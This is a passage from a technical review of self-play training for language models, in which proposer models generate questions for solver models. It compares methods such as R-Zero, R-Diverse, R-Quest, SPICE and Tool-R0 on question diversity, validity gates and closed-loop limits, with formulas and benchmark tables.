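Bailey and colleagues' usual method, which trains only on successful proofs of the harder theorems, kept the entropy stable. New theorems from the proposer also seemed to help keep it stable. They think CISPO could work with an added reward for randomness or a penalty for moving away from the original model. The experiment shows that the learnability reward can disappear while there is still plenty to learn, since more than a third of the targets remained unsolved.

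### Different wording, same problem

If proposers tend to narrow their focus, their questions should become repetitive. Sundaram and colleagues found this in proposers trained on learnability. Their questions had a Vendi score, a measure of diversity, about a third of that for SOAR's proposers, but the learnability runs had no penalty for repetition. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch.

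That penalty is easy to avoid. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, sort 200 training questions from R-Zero's fifth round by their underlying mathematical task. The three most common types made up 59.5 per cent of the sample. R-Zero's method split the largest type into 22 groups because the questions used different words and notation. The penalty depends on group size. If a type fills 30 per cent of a batch, each question should lose 0.30, but if the type is split evenly into 22 groups, each loses about 0.014.

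Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training while its questions became more alike. They measure similarity by the method of solution. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and a second model turns the function into a vector. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then comes out close to one about cars and wheels. The system, also called R-Diverse, stores the vectors of questions from earlier rounds, which R-Zero's penalty ignores, and subtracts a further penalty:

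½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25)

where *m* is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question and *a* is its average similarity to all of them. With *m* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half of the highest difficulty reward in this system. Stored questions also make up 30 per cent of the solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget earlier material.

GPT-4o judged whether each new question repeated any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent over training in R-Zero, but fell from 59 to 53 per cent in R-Diverse. Although more than half of its questions were still repeats, R-Diverse's Qwen3-4B solver improved in all five rounds and reached an average of 52.6 on seven mathematics tests. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9 by the fifth round. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and the stored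 questions, and 50.5 without the comparison by method of solution.

Even with the extra penalties, R-Diverse's questions stayed close to their target difficulty, at which the solver gets half of them right. In each round, the solver that the proposer had trained against answered between 47 and 50.5 per cent of a sample correctly, as judged against GPT-4o's answers. Measuring R-Zero's questions the same way would show whether the two systems differed only in variety.

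*OCNR* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how novel a question is to the solver. It trains a detector on the solver's internal representations of questions the solver has already practised on, and penalises the proposer when the detector judges that a new question resembles them. A question can therefore count as repetitive even if its wording and topic are new.

Li, Huang and colleagues reran these methods alongside their own system, R-Quest, which also rejects questions that the solver judges invalid. The table gives each method's average score on seven mathematics tests in its best of five rounds.

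| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

In a rerun by the developers of a rival method, R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero on the Qwen model shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.7. The two groups tested the models differently, since their scores for the untrained model also differ by 3.6 points. Comparing each method's best round also hides any benefit from avoiding a later decline. Still, the rerun gives little reason to think that novelty penalties make R-Zero's best round much better, and their main benefit may be preventing the decline that follows.

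### Blocking part of the proposer's vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues' *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* keeps the reward unchanged and restricts what the proposer can write. For each batch, the method blocks a new random 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, except those needed for the required format, so the proposer can't rely on one template.

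They measure diversity by overlap in wording, by the Vendi score, by the share of questions that differ clearly from those in every earlier round, and by *epiplexity*, an estimate of how much learnable structure a set of questions contains. In ordinary R-Zero training, the Vendi score and epiplexity had settled by the second round, while overlap in wording barely changed. Blocking tokens roughly halved the overlap and raised epiplexity by about 35 per cent.

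With 25 per cent of tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 per cent on six mathematics tests after five rounds, compared with 39.4 for R-Zero. Each figure averages three runs, and the difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the tests vary independently. Two other methods, which keep the proposer's output random by adjusting its training updates, reached 41.6 and 41.5 with little change in the length or vocabulary of the questions. So about half of the gain was possible without the changes in length and vocabulary that blocking produced.

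Blocking tokens also changed how difficult the questions were. In ordinary training, the average agreement among the larger solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92 between the first and second rounds. By the last round, only 6.4 per cent of the proposer's questions fell in the range that the gate accepts, compared with 17.6 per cent when tokens were blocked. The ordinary proposer mostly wrote questions that were too easy, even though its reward peaks at even odds. A defender of learnability could fairly argue that blocking tokens helped because it produced more questions of the right difficulty.

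Dineen and colleagues tried to isolate the questions' quality by keeping only last-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed and training a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 41.3 per cent on seven tests when trained on questions from the proposer with blocked tokens, and 38.2 per cent when trained on R-Zero's. This rules out wrong labels as the cause of the difference. Quantity could still explain part of it, because another model judged that the proposer with blocked tokens had produced about twice as many correct questions in that round.

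More varied questions didn't always improve the solver. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 25 per cent of tokens made the well-posed questions much more varied and left the number of correct ones about the same, but the solver's average fell from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15 per cent instead raised the average to 39.3. The method also made the solver worse when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

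### Separating difficulty from usefulness

There is now direct evidence that when difficulty is estimated from agreement among answers, middling difficulty can be a sign that a question is invalid. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5 per cent of R-Zero's questions valid in the first round and 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's gate accepts questions with middling agreement, and only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions it accepted were judged valid. By these figures, the gate was about 1.7 times as likely to accept an invalid question as a valid one.

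Li, Huang and colleagues then tested how the invalid questions affected the solver by training it on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired in the second. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the repairs, with instructions to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. On seven mathematics tests, the solver scored 46.5 after training on the original set and 49.9 after training on the repaired one. The untrained model scored 46.2, so the invalid questions seem to have cancelled nearly all the benefit of training. If the repairs preserved difficulty, this is the closest anyone has come to changing a question's usefulness while holding its difficulty constant. The experiment only covers invalid questions, though, and valid ones can also be useless.

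One option is to look for another automatic measure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tracked epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, over nine rounds of coding self-play. It found that both roles' rewards could rise while epiplexity remained unstable, so epiplexity measures something the rewards don't. But questions can contain a lot of learnable structure that is irrelevant to the problems one cares about, so epiplexity would also need checking against real improvement.

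SOAR could provide that check, since it already measures how much improvement each set of questions brings. Recording the solve rate of every question in those sets would show how well difficulty predicts improvement. Researchers could use the same records to test how well diversity, validity and epiplexity predict it.

A controlled experiment would be more convincing, and Lean suits it because the proofs are certain to be correct. Researchers could collect theorems from Bailey and colleagues' proposers, with and without targets in the prompt, and sort each collection into groups by solve rate. They would then train fresh copies of one solver on equal numbers of theorems from each group and count how many unsolved targets each copy could prove. If difficulty matters, the results should vary with solve rate within each collection. If the critics are right, the two collections should give different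 results even at the same solve rate. Both could easily be true. Sorting the theorems reliably would take many more than eight attempts at each.

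## Whether stable training depends on the reward or on filtering the questions

When self-play collapses, researchers usually try to fix a reward. For example, R-Diverse and OCNR penalise repetitive questions, and Bailey and colleagues' Guide scales the proposer's reward by relevance and clarity.

Pu and colleagues think stability depends mainly on the gate, the rule that decides which questions enter the training pool, rather than on the reward. They argue that a strict gate prevents collapse even when the rewards are poor. Two ablations from other groups fit this view. SeRL's solver collapsed when Fang and colleagues removed the filter on agreement, and removing the quality gate hurt Multi-Agent Evolve more than any other change did. But neither ablation shows whether a better reward could have replaced the gate. Testing this requires varying the gate and the rewards separately.

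### Switching the gate and the rewards separately

Pu and colleagues' system resembles Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both proposes the tasks and solves them, for up to 700 training steps.

The gate runs each program twice and adds it to the pool only if both runs finish and print the same output. With the gate off, every proposal that the system can parse enters the pool.

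The solver's reward has two versions. The grounded version gives 1 for an answer that matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic version rewards each answer with the fraction of the 16 attempts that gave it. If nine attempts give 4, five give 6 and two give 7, those answers earn 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, regardless of what the program prints.

The proposer's reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of eight fresh attempts that match a reference answer. The reference is Python's output in the grounded version and the output the proposer supplied when it wrote the question in the intrinsic version.

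As a control, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ABS(y)) means "if x is greater than y, give x − y, otherwise give the absolute value of y". The model can't have learned this language before, and an expression that evaluates always gives the same integer.

The table gives each run's final accuracy. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 in the control language.

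| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

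On Python, all three runs that used the gate learned, while all four without it collapsed. The same split appeared in working out a program's input and in writing code, two tasks the model wasn't training on.

The results are less clear in the control language. Without the gate, solvers fell below their starting accuracy when rewarded for agreement but stayed near it when rewarded for matching the interpreter. The test has only 150 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about four percentage points, and the score of 0.58 is not clearly worse than the scores with the gate on.

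### Two routes to collapse on Python

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, its attempts converged on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measured this by subtracting the solver's real accuracy from its agreement reward. Within about 200 steps the difference was close to 1, which means the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost never right.

Solvers can also collapse in this way under majority voting on fixed sets of sound questions, but bad questions probably make it easier. When a program has a definite output, attempts that trace it carefully tend to agree on the right answer, but when it crashes or prints something different each time, tracing gives them no shared answer, and the easiest way to agree is to settle on a default. In these runs, once the solver had settled on a false consensus, questions without a fixed answer earned more reward than clean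 ones, so low reward did not limit their influence on training.

The solvers rewarded for matching Python's output failed for a different reason. The pool filled with ambiguous programs, whose output depended on the order in which Python prints a set, on how it displays decimals or on side effects. A solver could read such a program correctly and still get no reward, so the reward no longer indicated whether the solver had understood the program.

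That explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14 per cent to almost zero. Purely random marks should leave a model's accuracy roughly unchanged, so training was presumably rewarding some wrong habit. The solver may, for example, have learned to give whatever answer the system treats as correct when a program crashes, but Pu and colleagues don't specify what that answer is.

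The control language helps to tell the two routes apart because its interpreter rules out variable output. Solvers with grounded rewards didn't collapse in that language. Solvers rewarded for agreement still did, so their failure doesn't depend on Python's quirks.

### Why a proposer with the right answers made things worse

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, giving the proposer access to Python's real output sped up the collapse on Python. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer judged against the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that the solver's attempts at these programs agree on an answer sooner, even when that answer is wrong.

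The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose three quarters of the attempts at one program agree on the right answer, and three quarters of the attempts at another agree on a wrong one. The solver's majority earns 0.75 in both cases. The grounded proposer earns 0.25 for the first program and at least 0.75 for the second. It therefore learns to find questions the solver gets wrong, and on each of them the solver earns a reward for agreeing on a mistake. A proposer judged against its own claimed output is less accurate at finding such questions.

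Nobody has tested either explanation, and the effect is uncertain. The evidence for it is the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. In the control language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 on Python, so any pressure from the proposer does little damage while the programs are sound.

### Letting some bad programs through

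Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. They tried seven shares from 0 to 100 per cent, with intrinsic rewards for both roles.

At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Python accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent but 0.004 at 40 per cent. This collapse did not show in an average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 at 40 per cent, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at 70 per cent.

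The gap would therefore give someone running self-play an early warning, but only if they can check real answers. The solver's reward alone never shows the problem, and a broad benchmark average may show it too late.

The sudden drop is less surprising because the pool can deteriorate quickly if the proposer drifts towards broken programs, even when the gate doesn't change. With a leak rate of 20 per cent, one in six admitted programs is bad if half the proposals fail the check, and nearly two in three are bad if nine in ten fail.

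Pu and colleagues also compare their threshold with a theoretical result about noisy marking on fixed questions. That result uses Youden's index, which here is the share of valid programs the gate admits minus the share of invalid programs it admits. A gate that admits every valid program and a share ε of invalid ones has an index of 1 − ε. The theory predicts harm only when the index is negative, which it never is here, yet the solver collapsed at an index of 0.6. They conclude that self-play amplifies noise because bad questions also change what the proposer writes next. That may be right, but the theory may not apply here, because it concerns errors in marking answers, while the leak admits bad questions to a solver whose answers aren't marked against the truth.

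Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5 per cent leak rate. It kept up with the strict run until step 400, but its accuracy was 0.420 against 0.674 at step 450 and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the gate is harmful even after the model has stabilised. But the same leak rate did almost no harm when it applied from the first step. It would be odd for a leak to do more harm when it starts later, so chance differences between runs seem a more likely explanation. If single runs can differ by 20 points or more, the estimate that the threshold lies between 20 and 40 per cent is only approximate.

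### A pool that almost stops growing

Late in training, the strict gate admitted only about 0.7 per cent of the proposer's questions to the pool. The proposer writes 128 questions per step, so it was adding roughly one new question per step.

Pu and colleagues attribute this to a "difficulty-matching window", not to the gate. They don't define the window, but their leak experiment supports their explanation. If most of the rejected proposals had been broken programs, a leak rate of 20 per cent would have let in about a fifth of them and raised the share of proposals entering the pool. That share didn't rise until training collapsed.

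In the gated run with grounded rewards, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps while new questions were arriving, then slowly until about step 440 by going over old ones, and then stalled. For much of the run, it was training on a nearly fixed collection of checked programs. The gated and ungated runs may therefore differ in how much new material reached the solver as well as in its quality, which affects how to interpret their stability. A useful control would limit the ungated run to new questions at the same rate.

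### Rewards that pay for impossible questions

The claim that no reward prevents collapse without a gate depends on which rewards the experiment tested. Pu and colleagues write the proposer's reward as 1 − *p*, with no exception for questions that the solver never gets right. An impossible question therefore earns the maximum reward of 1, while Absolute Zero's formula would give it 0.

The intrinsic version can reward the proposer for giving a wrong answer to an easy question. If the program prints 2 + 2 and the proposer gives the output as 5, all eight attempts will presumably produce 4. None will match the proposer's answer, so the proposer will get the full reward.

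Giving no reward for unsolved questions would not be enough to fix this. For example, a program might print a set of two words in an order that varies between runs. If half the solver's attempts happen to match the recorded order, the question gets a reward of 0.5 under Absolute Zero's formula and the maximum under R-Zero's. Absolute Zero both penalises and excludes programs that crash or change their output, but the experiment lacks a run with the penalty on and the gate off. If the penalty alone kept training stable, whether the questions are checked at all would matter more than whether the check is applied through the reward or the gate.

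The gate probably works better in practice because it filters questions from the first step. With a penalty, the solver trains on every bad question until the proposer learns to stop writing them. With the gate on, the flawed intrinsic reward also did no visible harm, since a false claim about a sound program affects only the proposer's reward.

### How far the result reaches

The strict gate gets its information from Python, so even the run with two intrinsic rewards used outside information: an interpreter had tested every program in the pool. The system learned only whether each program had a fixed output, not what the output was, and the solver's reward used no right answers. The rise in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.67 is therefore still striking, though some of it may have come from learning the answer format, since the starting model had no instruction training. The experiment shows that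 the outside check can be at the gate instead of in the reward, but it gives no evidence that the check can be dropped.

In the control language, solvers with grounded rewards were stable without a gate, which contradicts the claim read literally. Pu and colleagues answer that the interpreter acts as a gate there because it can't produce an ambiguous output. Their claim then becomes that questions need a fixed answer, by whatever means, which is more plausible and less surprising.

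It is also doubtful that a strict gate alone is enough for longer runs. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training with majority vote collapsed after 6,400 questions or more, on problems that a validity gate would have admitted. The gated runs here used at most 5,600 questions, at eight per step, so they may have stopped too soon to show the same failure, although they made more separate updates. The study also tested only one 4-billion-parameter model, apparently with one run per configuration.

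### Search Self-Play: answerable from the documents

A validity gate can work without running code. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that should lead back to it. The answers come from public training sets, so every question has a known target answer.

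The proposer's obvious way to win is to write a question that doesn't lead to the answer. To prevent this, the system first discards questions that are very short, contain the answer or involved no search. It then gives the solver all the documents the proposer found and has it answer without searching. The question enters training only if the solver answers correctly. During training, the solver has to find the documents itself.

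The reward is again 1 − *p*, so the proposer gets the full reward for questions the solver never answers. This is less dangerous here because the solver has already answered each admitted question once when given the documents. A question the solver then fails every time is hard to research but probably not impossible.

The proposer can still exploit the gate. For example, after reading five biographies, it can ask who was born earliest. The question is easy to answer from those five documents but meaningless to a solver searching all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated documents from other searches. If one of them describes someone born earlier, the solver gives a different answer and the gate rejects the question.

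The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column covers three tests that mostly require single facts, and the second covers four that require combining several.

| Version | Single facts | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four | 60.0 | 41.6 |
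| Check with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, nearly all the gain disappeared. The model still didn't collapse over a training run of 150 to 200 steps, probably because the reward was grounded. When a question doesn't lead to its answer, every attempt usually fails, so the group of attempts gives no training signal. Bad questions therefore waste training, whereas under a reward for agreement they would reinforce wrong answers. The check clearly helps on single facts. Its benefit on the harder tests is less clear, because the scores have a sampling error of about 1.5 points and three of the four versions with the check are within two points of the version without it.

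Lu and colleagues first included answerability in the training objective, alongside difficulty. They found this inefficient and switched to rejecting unanswerable questions. This directly supports filtering out unanswerable questions over rewarding answerability, though they don't quantify the difference.

Other runs suggest that the proposer's reward still matters when a check filters the questions. With the check on, training only the solver raised the overall average from 41.5 to 44.2, while training both roles raised it to 49.5. With the proposer fixed, the solver was soon getting about 90 per cent of its questions right, and its test scores began to fall. But part of the advantage of training both roles may come from extra practice with the search tool, because the proposer also searches and shares its weights with the solver. Training the proposer alone raised the single-fact average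 by nine points, though it lowered the other average by more than six.

### Gates where nothing can be executed

Sometimes questions can be written in a form that a program can answer. *EVE* (2026) does this for images. Its proposer writes code that transforms a picture, and the system builds a question whose answer follows from running the code. This guarantees that the answer is correct but limits what the questions can be about.

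For questions written in ordinary language, the filter that needs the least compute checks how often the solver's answers agree, but in R-Zero this filter raised the share of invalid questions. *Learning What to Practice* improves on it by rejecting a question when the vote shares of the two most common answers are too close. This would catch the ambiguous question about sharing sweets, but it would also reject a clear question that invites one common mistake, and it would still admit a question that the solver misreads in the same way nearly every time.

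*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's answer stays the same when the context changes. The model writes a question and an answer, then solves the question again without seeing what it wrote. It also rewords the question and solves that version. The question passes only if all three answers match. A second filter removes questions that the model already answers correctly every time. The method has no trained proposer. The model learns by self-distillation, in which a teacher copy sees the question with its worked answer, and a student copy that sees only the question learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions.

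On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5 per cent before training, 42.7 after training with no filter, 45.4 with the matching test and 47.7 with both filters. Filtering helped, but training on unfiltered questions still gave half the gain. Sick and colleagues also left the filters off and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. Self-distillation lost 1.9 points, while ordinary training to imitate the answers lost 5.7 and ended below the starting model. This is evidence against Pu and colleagues' view that what enters the pool matters more than how training uses it, although the runs were fairly short and had no proposer that could exploit the system. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors pass the matching test.

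A gate that relies on the model's own judgment may also weaken as the model changes. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied models that repeatedly write code and then train to imitate a selection of it. If the model writes a piece of code *c* with probability p(c) and the gate accepts it with probability r(c), the next model trains on code in proportion to

p(c) · r(c)

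When r(c) is the same for everything the model writes, it cancels out, and training proceeds as if there were no gate. Song and colleagues saw something close to this when a model scored its own code, with acceptance scores rising while correctness fell.

Song and colleagues also checked that code compiled and met basic quality rules. These checks kept the code runnable but didn't stop the decline, and every version ended below its starting point. This is consistent with the results from Pu and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In output prediction, a program that runs reliably is a complete question, and running it gives the answer. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the code is the answer, and compiling doesn't show that it does what the task requires. The training also differed, since Song and colleagues' models imitated accepted code and had no reward for solving problems.

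Li, Huang and colleagues nevertheless got a model-based gate to work for ten rounds. Before self-play begins, R-Quest's solver trains on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled, learning to answer the valid ones and to reply INVALID to the rest. During self-play it makes nine such attempts at each new question, and if more than half say INVALID, the gate rejects it. The verdict also enters the proposer's reward:

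r = ½ − u if u > ½, and otherwise r = n · min(s, 1 − s)

where *u* is the share of INVALID replies, *n* is 1 for a question that passes a check for novelty and 0 for one that doesn't, and *s* is the share of ordinary attempts that give the most common answer. Seven INVALID replies out of nine thus cost the proposer 0.28, while a valid, new question on which 60 per cent of the attempts agree earns 0.4.

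In the tenth round, R-Quest averaged 51.9 on seven mathematics tests, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6, well below the untrained model. R-Zero's solver seems to have reached the kind of false consensus that Pu and colleagues describe. By that round, its majority answer was right on only 2 per cent of its valid questions, compared with 55 per cent for R-Quest. When Li, Huang and colleagues removed the validity signal from R-Quest, training collapsed late in the run. Removing the novelty check caused a milder decline. Validity affects both the proposer's reward and the gate, so these runs can't show which of the two kept training stable.

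The gate was far from strict. On held-out questions, the tenth-round solver missed 14 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. That miss rate would fall within the range of leak rates that Pu and colleagues' solver tolerated, if the two settings are comparable. Rejecting valid questions wastes computation but doesn't put bad ones in the pool.

Over the ten rounds, the average accuracy of R-Quest's gate on valid and invalid questions rose from 65 to 73 per cent, so the gate did not drift into accepting every question. A version with a frozen gate did worse, with a best score of 49.9 over the first five rounds against 51.6 for R-Quest itself. The gate probably improved because each round reuses 10 per cent of the original labelled questions, so the solver keeps practising on judgments from a stronger model. Running R-Quest without those questions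 would show whether its gate can stay reliable when the model learns only from its own judgments.

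## Whether self-play can keep improving without outside material

R-Quest kept improving for longer than R-Zero, but it also kept training on labels from a stronger model. Researchers disagree about how far a model could improve in a closed loop, where no outside material is added after training begins. Some think a closed loop can keep improving a model because the model uses its existing knowledge poorly. Others think the loop soon exhausts that knowledge and that further progress needs documents, seed problems or tools.

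They also differ on which loops count as closed. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* counts a loop as open if a verifier, an environment or a rubric supplies information about the task. Absolute Zero is open by that test because Python marks the answers, although its developers describe it as learning from "zero data". R-Zero, which marks answers by vote, is closed on either view.

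### Knowing an answer and reaching it reliably

The best argument for a closed loop is that a learner can have enough information to solve a problem and still be unable to solve it. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, but finding it usually takes far more calculation than a person can do. Practice helps a player find good moves without teaching them any new rules.

Similarly, a solver that gets one kind of step right in one attempt out of twenty can already do that step, and training that raises the rate to nineteen in twenty needn't teach it any new fact. But if a problem needs five such steps, the chance of getting all five right rises from about one in three million to 77 per cent, so in practice the solver can now do problems that it would never have solved before.

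A proposer can also write questions that are too hard for it to answer. For example, it can multiply two large primes, give the product, and ask for the factors. Writing the question and checking the answer each take one multiplication, but finding the factors can take a very long search. Absolute Zero uses the same method in its abduction questions, which give a program's output and ask for an input.

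Self-play can't teach a model facts that it never learned and can't deduce, such as the result of an election held after its training data ends. The dispute is about reasoning, where a model could in principle improve a lot using what it already knows.

### Tool-R0: large gains that level off

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for the closed loop. It trains models to call software tools, such as a flight-booking function, with the right arguments. The proposer writes a user's request, a menu of available tools and the correct call. A program checks that the tool is on the menu, that the call includes every required argument and that the argument values appear in the request. The proposer's reward combines these checks, the solver's own rating of how well the call fits the request, and a difficulty term that is highest when the solver succeeds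 in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts.

After three rounds of Tool-R0, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tests of tool use had risen from 24.9 to 47.8. The same model reached at most 46.1 after training on any of four curated collections, which held between 4,000 and 210,000 examples. The five scores listed for Tool-R0 average 47.3, not 47.8, so its lead is probably a little over one point. People chose the subjects, the number of tools and the number of calls for the proposer to write about, so the loop wasn't completely closed, but they didn't supply any requests or answers.

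Acikgoz and colleagues then extended training to five rounds of 50 steps each. The smaller models gained most in the first round and typically peaked around the third, then levelled off or fell slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. The researchers suggest that the smaller models may have reached a "knowledge boundary".

Another possible explanation is that the larger model was at an earlier stage of the same curve, though five rounds are too few to tell. It had improved much more slowly, gaining 4.5 points in three rounds compared with 23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by then the two had almost the same score.

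Outside data could still improve the models after self-play. When the researchers trained the models from each round on ToolACE, one of the curated collections, the results were better than with ToolACE alone. After the third round, they were also better than with self-play alone.

A plateau can have causes other than a model running out of knowledge. Yu, Mou and colleagues report a similar pattern in models that train repeatedly on their own pseudo-labels. By the third round, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the labels. Repetitive questions could have the same effect, and *OCNR* reduces the later decline with a novelty reward that uses only the system's own past questions.

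### The argument from information

The case against closed loops often starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If T is the truth about a task, M the model and D the data that the model writes, then

I(T; D) ≤ I(T; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model's own data can't contain more information about the task than the model does. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* concludes that in a closed loop this information can only decrease, which makes collapse a predicted outcome.

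The theorem sets an upper limit on the information, but it doesn't by itself imply collapse, because the information can also stay the same. It also doesn't account for how much computation is needed. By this measure, a complete list of the best chess moves adds nothing to the rules, yet it would be extremely useful to a player.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper, tries to repair the argument by taking the learner's limits into account. Liu, Qi and colleagues consider all the models that fit within a given number of parameters and a given amount of computation. Among these, they look for the model P that minimises

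length of P + average of log(1 / P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data X given the model's predictions. For the best model, the first term is the *epiplexity*, which they treat as learnable information, and the second measures what still looks like noise.

Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to write down and leaves 900 bits of the data unexplained, while a richer rule takes 200 bits and leaves 400. The totals are 910 and 600 bits, so a learner that can use both rules does better with the richer one, and for that learner the data have an epiplexity of 200 bits. A learner too small to use the richer rule must use the first, and for it the same data have an epiplexity of 10 bits. By this definition, very easy questions contain little for a solver to learn, and so do questions far beyond its ability, which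 look like noise to it.

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if the learnable information in its data grows from round to round, and they set three conditions for this:

- Writing and checking questions must be easier than solving them, and the other roles must be updated as the solver improves.
- The model's size, or the computation it spends on each question, must grow as the data become richer.
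- The system must look for outside material that suits what the solver currently gets wrong. A fixed collection isn't enough, because the system eventually goes over the same ground.

Requiring growth seems too strong. A solver that learned the same amount from new questions in every round would also keep improving.

To estimate epiplexity, Liu, Qi and colleagues train a model on the questions and measure how much better it becomes at predicting them. If a token takes 5 bits to encode before training and 2 bits after, it contributes 3 bits to the estimate. In their first experiment, they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on coding questions from three proposers. Stronger proposers wrote questions with more learnable information, and questions that ask for a program had much more than questions that ask for its input or output. The amount rose with the size of the trained model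 and then fell, and they attribute the fall to memorisation by the larger models. This complicates their second condition, because it means a bigger model can learn less from the same data.

The unstable epiplexity mentioned earlier comes from their second experiment, a run of Absolute Zero's method on a 3-billion-parameter model in which the solver also got worse and the proposer's questions became repetitive. These results fit the argument, but they come from one small run. The researchers also didn't test the remedy, because they trained no system that met their three conditions.

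### Documents: SPICE

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer real documents from a collection of 20,000, half mathematical and half on general subjects. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text, but as solver it sees only the question. The documents therefore change both the proposer's prompt and how answers are checked.

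The formula for the proposer's reward uses only the solver's results:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p)

The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0.37 when it succeeds once in eight attempts. Questions in the wrong format get −0.1. The documents affect the reward only by supplying the answers that determine *p*.

The table gives averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The larger fixed proposer is Qwen3-32B-Instruct, which wrote questions from the same documents but was not trained as a proposer.

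| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger fixed proposer, with documents | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first with all four models. The fixed proposer, however, did worse than R-Zero with both 8-billion-parameter models, even though it was larger and had the documents. Adapting the proposer to the solver therefore seems to matter, as well as giving it documents.

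SPICE also kept improving over a fairly long run of 640 steps. Liu, Jin and colleagues tested later versions of the solver on questions from the proposer at step 200, and the success rate rose from 55 to 85 per cent. When they tested the solver from step 200 on questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent. So both roles were still changing, but the questions were SPICE's own, so these results don't show how much the solver improved on other questions.

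When the researchers removed the documents, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 43.9 to 40.7. This is the most direct comparison of an open and a closed loop, but removing the documents took away both the passages in the prompt and the reliable answers, and either loss could explain the drop. Showing the proposer the documents but marking answers by vote would separate the two effects.

Changing the kind of document gives a better idea of whether the content matters.

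| Documents | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
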